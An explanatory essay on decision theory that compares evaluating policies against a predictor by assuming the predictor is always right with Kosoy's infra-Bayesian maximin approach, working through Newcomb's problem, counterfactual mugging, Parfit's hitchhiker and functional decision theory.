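# Choosing a policy against a predictor: assuming the predictor is right, or planning for the worst case

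## Newcomb's problem, policies and two ways of treating a predictor

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on things outside the agent's control. Usually those things happen regardless of what the agent chooses, just as rain falls whether or not anyone carries an umbrella. In a smaller group of problems, the environment contains a predictor, which forecasts what the agent will choose and acts on that forecast before the agent chooses. The predictor, often called Omega, might be a good judge of character or a computer powerful enough to simulate the agent.

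Comparing two options is awkward when a predictor is involved, because the agent needs to know what the predictor would have done in each case, and only one case will ever occur. One approach assumes, for every option, that the predictor would have foreseen it. Another has an imagined opponent make the prediction, gives the agent a reward whenever that prediction is wrong, and chooses the option with the best worst case. The two approaches often choose the same option. Their supporters disagree partly about whether the first has a definite meaning.

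### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in a 1969 essay. In the version Schmidtz and Wright give in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. Both boxes are opaque in Nozick's version, but the problem has the same structure. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take that box alone. Nozick's agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright assume that the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, so that they have a number to calculate with. There are four possible payoffs.

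| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under both of the best-known theories, the agent should maximise expected utility. To find an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the largest total. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

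Causal decision theory counts only what an option causes. By the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the box or not, and the choice can't change that. Let q be the agent's probability that the box is full. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 plus $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The table gives the same result without probabilities. Taking both dominates taking one, because the lower row beats the upper row in each column. The agent also knows that a friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. Standard causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both. That could change if the predictor works by running a simulation, because the agent might be the simulation, and its choice would then help cause the predictor to fill the box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy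 via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies how far this possibility can bring causal decision theory towards taking one box.

Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about everything else, including the forecast. It weights each payoff by the probability of the forecast given the choice. With a 90 percent accurate predictor, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so the agent should take one box. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever p exceeds 0.5005.

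That calculation assumes that "right 90 percent of the time" means the predictor correctly foresees each choice 90 percent of the time. Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975, as Schmidtz and Wright note, that the phrase most naturally describes how often a forecast comes true. Suppose the predictor forecasts one box for 10 players out of 100 and two boxes for the other 90, and 90 percent of each group do as forecast. Then 18 players take one box, 9 from each group, and the predictor foresaw that choice for only half of them. Taking one box still has the higher expected value, but that value falls from $900,000 to $500,000.

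Nozick objected to the evidential answer with a case that he thought had the same causal structure as Newcomb's problem. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease, and the genes for the disease also incline people towards academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but he reasons that if he goes into athletics he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick called it wild to choose a career on that basis, because nothing Joe does now can change who his father was. Schmidtz and Wright conclude that a probabilistic link between an act and an outcome matters only where the act might influence the outcome. They would take both boxes if they knew their choice did not affect the contents, and one box if they could not rule out that it did.

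This is a good objection to treating every correlation as a reason, but it is less clear whether it carries over to Newcomb's problem. Joe's genes affect him without anyone forming a view of how he deliberates, whereas the predictor forecasts the very deliberation the agent is now going through. People who take one box also receive nine times as much on average. Defenders of two boxes can reply that young athletes in Joe's position are healthier on average too, so the averages alone don't settle the question. The dispute has continued along roughly these lines for more than fifty years.

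### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

Both theories also fail on a second problem, counterfactual mugging, according to the people who use it. The predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent to pay 0.1. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent a prize of 1, but only if it has forecast that the agent would have paid on heads. The problem gets its name because the prize on tails depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had things gone differently.

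Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs the agent 0.1 and refusing costs nothing. Under causal theory the agent refuses, because paying brings about nothing good. Under evidential theory it also refuses, because it has already seen heads, and there is no prize after heads, whatever paying might be evidence for. Before the toss, however, an agent of the kind that pays expects ½ × 1 − ½ × 0.1 = 0.45, while one of the kind that refuses expects 0. Over a thousand rounds, the agent that pays collects about 500 in prizes and hands back about 50, while the agent that refuses gains and loses nothing.

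The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who has worked on problems of this kind at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the story with larger sums in a March 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. In her version the payment is $100 and the prize is $1 million, so an agent that pays when asked gains $499,950 on average. She said that an agent following either classical theory would gladly commit before the toss to paying, but would need "an external crutch" to do so.

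What separates the two points of view is the thing under evaluation. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might receive, and policy selection means choosing the whole rule at once, before any observation arrives. In most problems it makes no difference whether the agent selects a policy or waits and picks its actions one at a time. Write π for a policy, o for an observation and π(o) for the action the policy gives on seeing o. Where nothing in the environment forecasts the agent, the expected utility of a one-step policy is a sum with a separate term for each observation:

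U(π) = Σ P(o) × u(o, π(o))

Here P(o) is the probability of the observation and u the value of acting that way after it. Each action appears in one term only, so an agent that picks the best action after each observation has thereby picked the best policy. In counterfactual mugging the sum looks different:

U(π) = ½ × prize(π(heads)) − ½ × payment(π(heads))

The action on heads now also appears in the term for tails, because the predictor uses its prediction of that action there. An agent that waits until it sees heads before choosing an action optimises only the term for heads, and so loses the payoff on tails.

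Somebody who has just seen heads may find this unconvincing. The prize is already gone, and a better average over tosses that could have come out differently doesn't make up for losing 0.1. The argument for paying is strongest when the game repeats, because the payer then actually receives the gains. For a single toss, it depends on judging the choice from the agent's position before the toss, which not everyone will accept. The same disagreement arises if the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is made transparent. Schmidtz and Wright would then take both boxes whatever they saw. According to *coherent care*, an essay on the subject, an agent following updateless decision theory, which evaluates policies, would leave the $1,000 even when the large box is visibly empty.

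Choosing a policy rather than an action does not settle how to treat the predictor. In the original Newcomb's problem the agent receives only one possible observation, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action. An agent that compared the two policies while holding the contents of the opaque box fixed would still take both boxes. When Cooper and colleagues say that optimising the policy in advance leads to taking one box, they mean a calculation in which the forecast varies with the policy. That dependence needs to be justified, and the expression prize(π(heads)) above assumed it without argument.

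### Two ways to let the forecast vary

The first method is to suppose, for each policy, that the predictor would have forecast that policy, work out the expected utility on that supposition, and choose the policy with the highest figure. Call this the always-right assumption. In Newcomb's problem, it gives $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one. In counterfactual mugging, it gives an expected utility of 0.45 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent pays. Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory are three related attempts to make the supposition exact by deriving it from a general account of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, present policy selection and logical counterfactuals together as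 two recent insights that point towards promising research, which suggests that nobody had a finished definition of logical counterfactuals in 2015.

Kosoy's method starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is best. Maximin needs no probabilities, only a list of what might happen. It also works when the agent knows only some of the probabilities. Suppose the agent knows only that an event's probability is between 0.3 and 0.45. A ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs is worth at least 0.3 in expectation, and a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't is worth at least 0.55, so an agent using maximin picks the second ticket.

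On AXRP, Kosoy used the same interval to illustrate hypotheses in infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning and decision that she developed with Alex Appel. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what will happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, in its simplest form, is a closed convex set of distributions (convex meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member), and the agent judges each policy by its worst case over the set. A hypothesis can then describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might require every odd-numbered bit in an endless sequence to be zero and put no constraint on the even-numbered ones.

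Kosoy argued that an agent cannot have a complete model of a predictor that is modelling the agent, because the agent might then look up the forecast and do the opposite. The forecast is therefore one of the things a hypothesis leaves open, and an imagined opponent, whom she calls Murphy after Murphy's law, chooses it to the agent's disadvantage.

Maximin does badly with the original payoffs. It takes both boxes, because that guarantees $1,000, while taking one box might yield nothing. Kosoy therefore adds a very large reward whenever the forecast is wrong. The effect is easiest to see in another layout of the same four payoffs with columns for whether the predictor is right, which Schmidtz and Wright also give.

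| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Assuming the predictor is always right removes the right-hand column, which covers the cases where the predictor is wrong. Kosoy's method keeps the column but replaces both entries with an outcome so good for the agent that Murphy will never choose it. Either way, the agent compares a million for taking one box with a thousand for taking both, so it takes one box.

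When Kosoy put the proposal forward, a reader summarized it as nearly this substitution. The reader said that an agent selecting a policy can drop "the counterfactual belief that the predictor is always right", assume instead a reward for every wrong prediction, and then use maximin. Kosoy thought the summary was about right. She added that this belief "is not really well-defined", and she thought this was why people had struggled for so long with timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. Her own procedure, she said, was perfectly well-defined.

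She made the same point on AXRP, saying that updateless decision theory had no formal mathematical definition until infra-Bayesianism supplied one. She was recommending a rival theory, and during the conversation she narrowed her claim for it from solving all the paradoxes of this type to solving a very large class of them. But her complaint about the always-right assumption doesn't depend on the merits of her theory. The assumption looks harmless in Newcomb's problem because we are told how the predictor responds to each choice, but less so when we have only a description of the agent and its surroundings.

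Suppose an agent's program leads it to take both boxes. The predictor examined the program, forecast this choice and left the opaque box empty. If the agent had taken one box instead, either the forecast would have been wrong or it would have been different too. The always-right assumption requires the second. But it doesn't specify what else would have to change along with the forecast, or why the forecast should change with the agent's choice when a coin toss that merely happened to match the choice should not. What would a definition of the assumption have to include for it to serve as a general method, and not just as a way to describe a few examples?

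## What the assumption that the predictor is always right can mean

### Conditioning on the choice

The simplest definition concerns only the agent's beliefs, which give probability zero to every world in which the prediction differs from the choice. The agent then calculates the expected payoff given each choice, as evidential decision theory does. It therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and it pays in counterfactual mugging if it conditions on whole policies before the coin toss.

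On this definition, the predictor's perfection hardly matters, since conditioning on the choice already favours taking one box once the accuracy passes 50.05 percent. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* defends the stronger claim that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference here, and that people who think so are under a well-documented cognitive illusion. In that paper, "infallible" means that the forecast is certain to be correct about what the agent actually chooses, which leaves open what the forecast would have been had the agent chosen differently.

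It matters more whether the predictor knows something about the agent that the agent doesn't. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, studies a version in which the predictor estimates the probability that the player, Alice, will take one box, and then fills the opaque box with that probability. Suppose Alice puts her own chance of taking one box at 60 percent and believes that the predictor has exactly the data she has. Then she already knows that the box has a 60 percent chance of being full, and she learns nothing more about it from her eventual choice. One box is worth $600,000 to her and both are worth $601,000. She prefers one box only if she thinks the predictor's extra data lets it know a good deal more about her decision than she does.

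Conditioning also fails when D has probability zero, because the probability of T given D is the probability of both divided by the probability of D. An agent that is certain it will take one box therefore can't evaluate taking both. To avoid this, Hoang splits Alice into a system that forms beliefs and a system that decides, and assumes that the first never becomes certain what the second will do. He thinks this is realistic, because the deciding system might change slightly after Alice inspects it and before it runs. The assumption seems fair for a person but is more awkward for a program that can work out its own output. Such a program would take the other option only if it malfunctioned, so it would have to judge that option by worlds in which it malfunctions and the predictor foresaw the malfunction.

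Even with that gap closed, an agent can't always expect to take the option it rates highest. Hoang proves this with a predictor that knows the probability the agent gives to opening each of n boxes, and puts a prize in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n. With two boxes and probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, the agent knows the prize is in the second box but still gives a 70 percent probability to opening the first. In general, the agent gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to opening a box without the prize. A list of payoffs for each choice doesn't capture how the predictor reacts to the agent's uncertainty.

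Joe's choice of career is evidence about who his father was. If the link between the genes and the career is perfect, conditioning treats it exactly as it treats a perfect forecast. Anyone who thinks that Joe should ignore his genes and that the player should take one box must therefore take the assumption that the predictor is always right to mean more than a correlation.

### Letting the past vary

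The assumption might also include a claim about what the predictor would have done if the agent had chosen differently. Suppose the agent took both boxes and got $1,000. Would the opaque box have held a million if the agent had taken it alone? Philosophers usually answer such questions by looking at the closest possible world in which the agent takes one box, meaning the one most similar to the actual world in the respects that count. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) describes people who take one box as holding that the prediction is also different in that world, and people who take both as holding that the prediction stays the same and is therefore wrong.

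David Lewis called a counterfactual "backtracking" when it runs from a later event to an earlier one, and his standard for evaluating counterfactuals normally excludes them. Under that standard, we keep the past as it was until shortly before the choice, suppose a small violation of the laws of nature that lets the agent choose differently, and let the laws run from there. The forecast was made earlier, so it stays the same. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out the odd consequence that either "if I took one box, the predictor would have predicted that" or "if I took both, the predictor would have predicted that" is false, even if the predictor has never made a mistake and never will. There is only one forecast, and it can't match both choices. The paper questions whether English conditionals work like this, since we often use them to reason backwards. For example, a passenger might say that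 if the train had arrived on time, it would have left on time.

The choice of standard decides the whole problem. Wolfgang Schwarz gives the usual formula for a decision theory based on counterfactuals, from a 1978 paper by Gibbard and Harper:

EU(A) = Σ Cr(A > O) × V(O)

In the formula, V(O) is the value of outcome O, and Cr(A > O) is the agent's credence that O would result if the agent did A. Changing only what is held fixed in assessing that credence can change the choice. If the agent holds the predictor's accuracy fixed and lets the past vary, the credence that taking one box would yield $1 million is 1, so the agent takes one box. If the agent holds the past fixed, the credence that the opaque box is full is the same for both choices, so the agent takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

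Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, argued for the backtracking standard. He granted that the contents of the box don't depend causally on the choice, but pointed out that they follow logically from it if the agent is completely certain that the forecast is correct. He thought this logical dependence was at least as important as the causal kind. J. Howard Sobel, who wrote *Infallible predictors* (1988), defended taking both boxes. He also thought that in some other problems where the agent is sure that its choice has a matching forecast, no choice is rational, because none would survive the agent's own reflection on it.

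Most writers assumed that this dispute about counterfactuals would settle what to do. John Martin Fischer disagreed, claiming that people who take both boxes can accept that the forecast would have been different if they had chosen differently, and still rely on the dominance argument. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, calls Fischer's argument ingenious but tries to show that it fails.

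Each standard has a drawback if the laws of nature are deterministic, because a different choice would then require either a broken law or a different beginning of the universe. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, observes that we want to deny both, and that standard theories of counterfactuals have to accept one. He offers a theory meant to avoid this dilemma, which Schwarz explains in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* but doesn't find convincing. Lewis's standard accepts the broken law, and a backtracker who keeps the laws has to accept the different beginning. But a different beginning could change a great deal besides the forecast, and the assumption that the predictor is right doesn't limit those other changes.

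*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) makes backtracking precise by giving it a formal semantics in structural causal models, which are systems of equations that determine each variable from its causes. The usual way to evaluate a counterfactual in such a model is to replace one equation, so that the variable takes a new value whatever its causes were. The backtracking semantics keeps every equation and changes the background conditions instead. It suits diagnosis, where a doctor asks what must have been different earlier for a patient to be healthy now. This is progress, but somebody has to supply the equations first, and the semantics applies as readily to Joe's genes as to the predictor's forecast. The paper also acknowledges that questions about what causes what may call for the usual kind of counterfactual.

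### Two games in one story

David Wolpert and Gregory Benford think neither side wins the argument because the problem is not fully specified. In *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), they call the person who takes one box Fearful and the person who takes both Realist, and write down the probabilities each assumes. Let y be the choice and g the forecast.

Fearful: P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

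Realist: P(y, g) = P(g) × P(y)

Fearful and Realist each set P(y), the probability of each choice. In Fearful's game, the prediction algorithm has already fixed the probability of each forecast given each choice, so taking one box is best if the algorithm is accurate enough. In Realist's game, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast independently of the choice, and taking both boxes is best whatever that probability is.

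The two games conflict. Suppose a player tosses a fair coin to decide. If the algorithm in Fearful's game is perfect, the forecast always matches the choice. In Realist's game the forecast is independent of the toss, so it matches half the time, whatever probabilities the predictor uses. An algorithm that was right 90 percent of the time would also conflict with Realist's game, so Wolpert and Benford call perfect accuracy a "red herring". They add that the contradiction doesn't depend on the payoffs or the order of events. The same puzzle arises if the algorithm runs after the choice, provided the player doesn't know its result.

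Once we specify one of the games, there is a single correct answer. This diagnosis is useful, but it gives little help to someone facing the boxes who doesn't know which game they are playing. A causal decision theorist can also accept Fearful's probabilities as a record of how forecasts and choices correlate, and still ask what the choice changes. Wolpert and Benford say they can resolve the paradox without any concept of causality, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks the problem is about causality. Maitzen and Wilson go further in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, arguing that the problem's description generates a regress and so never sets up a definite choice.

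### When the agent has the map

Fearful's game contains what the always-right assumption needs, a fixed rule that goes from the choice to the forecast. For problems with several observations, the rule has to start from a policy. Call it a policy-to-outcome map: a function M that gives, for each policy π, the probability distribution over what happens if the agent follows π and the predictor correctly foresees it. The value of a policy is then

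V(π) = Σ M(π)(x) × u(x)

where x ranges over outcomes and u(x) is the utility of each. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value.

In one kind of case, the problem itself specifies the map. The agent writes a program and hands it over. The predictor runs a copy and fills the boxes according to what the copy does, and then the original program plays. The same arrangement works for counterfactual mugging. In both problems the agent compares what each program would earn, which is ordinary maximisation and requires no special theory of counterfactuals. Causal decision theory gives the same answer, because the agent submits the program before the prediction is made and so helps to cause it.

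That is also why the case doesn't settle the original problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) stresses that the player must have ample time to think after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes. Deliberation before that point might causally influence the forecast, and then causal and evidential decision theory need not disagree. The paper also objects to a common version of the story in which the predictor examines the player's brain state, because this restricts the predictor unduly and a brain state alone isn't enough for highly reliable prediction.

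So the whole difficulty is obtaining the map. An agent usually has a description of its surroundings, which may include a predictor that has already done something. It has to work out which parts of that description would be different under each policy. A programmer who sets up a tournament can decide which parts those are. Timeless and functional decision theory are attempts to derive the answer by supposing that the agent's computation has a different output everywhere it runs.

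### Parfit's hitchhiker

Some policies seem to have no place in the map. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. In Yudkowsky's (2016) version, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, both are selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying facial expressions and can tell whether people are being honest. The driver will take the traveller to town only if the traveller is going to pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying.

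In Chris Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, the traveller loses 1,000,000 by staying in the desert and 50 by paying. Readers in the online community he was writing for agreed that the traveller should pay, but Leong found it surprisingly hard to say why when the driver predicts perfectly. To judge a traveller who never pays, we want to know what that traveller would do in town, but a perfect predictor never takes such a traveller there. Supposing that the traveller is in town therefore contradicts the problem, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so it is unclear what the driver predicted.

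It doesn't help to say that the driver's forecasts never turn out wrong, as the four possible cases show.

| | Driver forecasts payment | Driver forecasts no payment |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller would pay in town | Reaches town and pays; the forecast is right | Stays in the desert; nothing tests the forecast |
| Traveller would not pay in town | Reaches town and keeps the money; the forecast is wrong | Stays in the desert; nothing tests the forecast |

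Only one of these cases contains a mistake. A driver who left everyone in the desert would have a perfect record, even if some of the travellers would have paid. For willingness to pay to get the traveller to town, the assumption must also exclude the upper right-hand case, which means it must cover what a traveller left in the desert would have done in town.

Leong considers two simpler solutions. One is to give the driver a tiny chance of error. If the driver picks a number from 1 to 10,000 and wrongly accepts non-payers only when it is 1, we can imagine a non-payer in town even when the number was 120. But an agent might reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one, so this changes the question. The other is to have the driver predict whether the traveller's presence in town is logically coherent. Leong can't see what it would mean to commit to an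 action in an impossible situation, and since everything follows from any contradiction, all impossible situations would look alike.

His own answer separates a situation from the input that represents it. The traveller receives a sequence of observations, such as being in the desert and then being in town. A fixed procedure f turns the sequence o into a label for a model of the world, and the traveller's decision algorithm d turns that label into an action. The driver's forecast is d(f(o)), the action the algorithm gives for that label. A traveller who never pays can't be in town, but the algorithm still outputs "don't pay" for the label "in town", so the map is easy to write down. Travellers whose algorithm gives "pay" reach town and lose 50, while the others stay in the desert and lose 1,000,000.

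This works well for a program, which has a definite output for every input, but it is less clear that it works for a person. If someone firmly intends never to pay and believes the driver is infallible, finding himself in town is good evidence that something he believed is false. Leong accepts that the algorithm could treat its model as mistaken at that point. The driver would have to predict how the person responds to that surprise, and the response might differ from what he does in ordinary towns. Leong later noticed that updateless decision theory already used something very similar. According to *Perfect Predictor*, a short reference page he created, that theory avoids the issue by evaluating maps from inputs to outputs. Leong also tried the approach on the question of what would follow if the 1000th digit of pi were even. He thought it removed the contradiction but gave few hints about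 how to solve such problems in general.

Considering the agent's inputs also helps when the predictor reveals its prediction. *Decision Theory is multifaceted* describes a perfect predictor that writes M or N on a piece of paper, depending on which the agent will choose, and hands the paper to the agent. An agent that reads the letter and chooses the other option makes the predictor wrong every time. Even a deterministic agent can do this. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* points out that a simple deterministic machine can take a prediction of its output, 0 or 1, and output the other. If the agent instead chooses whichever letter is on the paper, either prediction would be correct, so assuming the predictor is right doesn't determine which one it makes.

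Leong replied in the comments that the predictor may know that the agent will choose N after reading M and M after reading N. It can be right about both responses, but it can't write down the choice without changing it. To give the map a value here, we need a rule for what the predictor writes for each whole policy, and the assumption that the predictor is right doesn't give us one. The same difficulty arises when the agent can see into a box, because the contents reveal the forecast.

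### Perfect Prediction Equilibrium

For one class of games, a rigorous theory exists that needs no separate map. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014) ask which outcome rational players could all foresee and still bring about. The games are finite and have no chance moves, and the players move in turn, knowing every earlier move. No player is indifferent between two outcomes. Each player is rational in the way that people who take one box are, believing that if she were to move differently, the earlier players would have anticipated it. All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

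The smallest example has two players. Peter can refuse to deal, which gives both players 0, or he can cooperate. If he cooperates, Mary can cooperate too, which gives both 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and Peter −1. The usual method, backward induction, starts with the last move. Mary would cheat because she prefers 2 to 1, so Peter refuses and both get 0.

Fourny and colleagues start at the beginning and eliminate outcomes that the players couldn't foresee without preventing them.

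1. Suppose the players foresee that Mary will cheat. Peter would then refuse, because 0 is better for him than −1, and Mary would never get to move. The forecast defeats itself, so they discard that outcome.
2. Peter now compares refusing, which gives him 0, with cooperating, which can only lead to 1. He cooperates.
3. Mary has one outcome left, and she cooperates.

In larger games the players repeat the procedure at each node they reach. They discard an outcome if the player about to move has another branch in which every remaining outcome is better for that player. When everything left in one branch is better for the player than everything left in the others, the player takes that branch. Fourny and colleagues prove that exactly one outcome survives in every game of this class, and that no other outcome is better for both players. The second result holds because each discarded outcome was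 worse for the player then moving than every outcome left in some other branch. The final outcome passed the same test, so it is at least as good for that player as the discarded one.

Peter and Mary are in much the same position as the driver and the traveller, and the same objection applies. Once Peter has cooperated, nothing seems to stop Mary from taking 2. According to Fourny and colleagues, she rules it out because Peter would have foreseen it and refused to cooperate, and then she wouldn't have the choice. Someone who takes both boxes would reply that she does have the choice, so taking 2 would only show that Peter was wrong. The theory doesn't refute this reply. Fourny and colleagues regard the two ways of reasoning as equally rational and work out what follows from one of them. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018) notes that the players don't have to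 be perfect predictors, as long as they believe they are.

The equilibrium is also a single path through the game. It assigns no action to positions the players never reach, and the theory doesn't assume that players would be rational there. That keeps impossible situations out of the theory, but it means the equilibrium isn't a policy in the sense of a rule for every observation. Counterfactual mugging falls outside the class because it starts with a coin toss. Newcomb's problem also falls outside it if we draw it as a game in which the predictor moves first, because the player doesn't know what the predictor did. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends the approach to games with hidden moves. The extended theory includes games in which the players choose simultaneously, some of which have no equilibrium.

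## Timeless and functional decision theory: counterfactuals from a graph of computations

An agent that follows timeless or functional decision theory includes its own decision process in its model of the world. If that process had a different output, Joe's genes would stay the same, but the forecast would change if the predictor reached it by running the process or reasoning about it.

### A node for the computation

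Both theories evaluate counterfactuals using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version of the ordinary method for causal models. His version draws the model as a graph, with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets one variable, ignores the arrows leading into it, and recomputes every variable downstream. *Decision theory*, an essay on how agents might use the method, illustrates it with the question of how many people would have gone to the beach if last Wednesday had been sunny. We set the weather to sunny, ignore the season that normally affects it, leave the day of the week alone, and recompute the number of people at the beach.

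In Newcomb's problem, an agent using causal decision theory intervenes on its own action in a causal graph. The forecast came earlier, so no arrow runs from the action to the forecast, and the agent takes both boxes.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argues that ordinary causal graphs leave out the connection between separate machines doing the same calculation. He imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, but you haven't done the multiplication. You know only that the answer is 669,186 or 669,168, and you think each is equally likely. In an ordinary causal graph, nothing links the two screens once you know the full physical state of both machines. The graph therefore gives a 50 percent chance that the screens will disagree, even though you should expect them to match. You are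 still unsure about the arithmetic, because inspecting the hardware didn't tell you the answer.

He therefore adds a node for the product of 678 and 987, with arrows to both screens. The node describes our uncertainty, not a physical influence on the calculators. We can learn what one screen will show by looking at the other, but once we know the product, looking at one screen gives us no further information about the other.

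Yudkowsky then treats the agent's decision in the same way, as the output of a computation that may run in more than one place. Andy is a mind running on a computer, so the predictor can copy him exactly. It copies him at 7:00, runs the copy through the whole problem, and puts the million in the opaque box if and only if the copy takes one box. Andy himself chooses at 8:00. The graph has these arrows:

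- Andy's state at 7:00 → the copy's choice, and Andy's choice at 8:00
- the output of Andy's decision computation → the same two choices
- the copy's choice → the contents of the opaque box
- the contents and Andy's choice → the payoff

Timeless decision theory intervenes on the output of the computation. If we set it to "one box", the copy takes one box, the predictor fills the opaque box, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If we set it to "both boxes", the copy takes both, the opaque box stays empty, and Andy gets $1,000. So he takes one box, without believing that his choice sends a signal into the past.

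The main argument for intervening there is consistency. Suppose Bob, a causal decision theorist, has watched a thousand games and learned to infer the contents of the box from the player's choice. On his own turn, he switches to a graph in which his choice isn't connected to the contents. He then imagines a world in which one computation gives two different answers, which he can see is impossible.

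Andy also imagines something impossible, because his computation has only one output and so at least one of the two worlds he compares could never have happened. Yudkowsky accepts this, but says that Andy doesn't yet know which world is impossible. This is a real difference as long as Andy is unsure what he will do, or at least allows a tiny chance that further thought will change his mind, but it is less help to a program that has proved a theorem about its own output.

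### The rule of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, turn the idea into a formula. Let P be the agent's probabilities, G its graph, x what it has observed, and V the utility of the result. The graph covers the outputs of mathematical functions as well as physical events. One node, F(x), stands for the output of the agent's own decision function after it observes x. The rule is

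FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E[V | do(F(x) = a)]

In the same notation, causal decision theory is

CDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

The agent can refer to the node for its own output without knowing the node's value, so the definition isn't circular. In Newcomb's problem, the rule gives the same expected values as conditioning on the choice. With a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, the values are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

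The two formulas also treat observations differently. A causal decision theorist conditions on what it has seen, while an agent following functional decision theory uses it only to pick which node to intervene on. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if it forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose also that the agent would take both boxes if the large one were empty. Setting F(full) to "leave the $1,000" gives 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Setting it to "take both" gives $11,000, as before. So the agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million, because it thinks that if its function gave the other answer, the large box would probably be empty. For the same reason it pays in counterfactual mugging, where the node for heads also has an arrow to the prize after tails.

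Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind these arrows subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. If that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour subjunctively depends on the other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green calculator.

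Unlike conditioning on the choice, this gives the theory a reason to treat the predictor differently from Joe's genes. The difference can cost money, as a problem called XOR blackmail shows. An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how the agent would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter if the house is sound and the agent would pay, or if the house has termites and the agent would refuse. Otherwise it sends nothing.

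Suppose the letter arrives. An evidential decision theorist reasons that paying would mean the house is sound and refusing would mean it has termites, so it pays. In the graph for functional decision theory, arrows run from F(letter) to the payment and to whether the letter arrives, but none runs to the termites, so paying doesn't affect whether the house has them. Let p be the probability of termites before any letter. The expected cost of paying is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, and the expected cost of refusing is p × $1,000,000, so the agent refuses. Paying would give the predictor a reliable way to collect $1,000 from people with sound houses.

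### What the rule takes as given

These calculations were easy because we drew the graphs ourselves, knowing what the predictor does. Yudkowsky and Soares first write down a more ambitious rule, which would update the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which any chosen logical sentence is true, but they say "it's not clear how to define" the operation this needs. They instead require that somebody supply the graph G, just as causal decision theory requires a causal graph.

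Pearl has an account of how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent for dependence on a computation. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". They also concede that functional decision theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals that suppose something logically impossible. A function that returns "one box" does so in every possible world, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is always 7,336. To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent has to suppose that this function returns something else.

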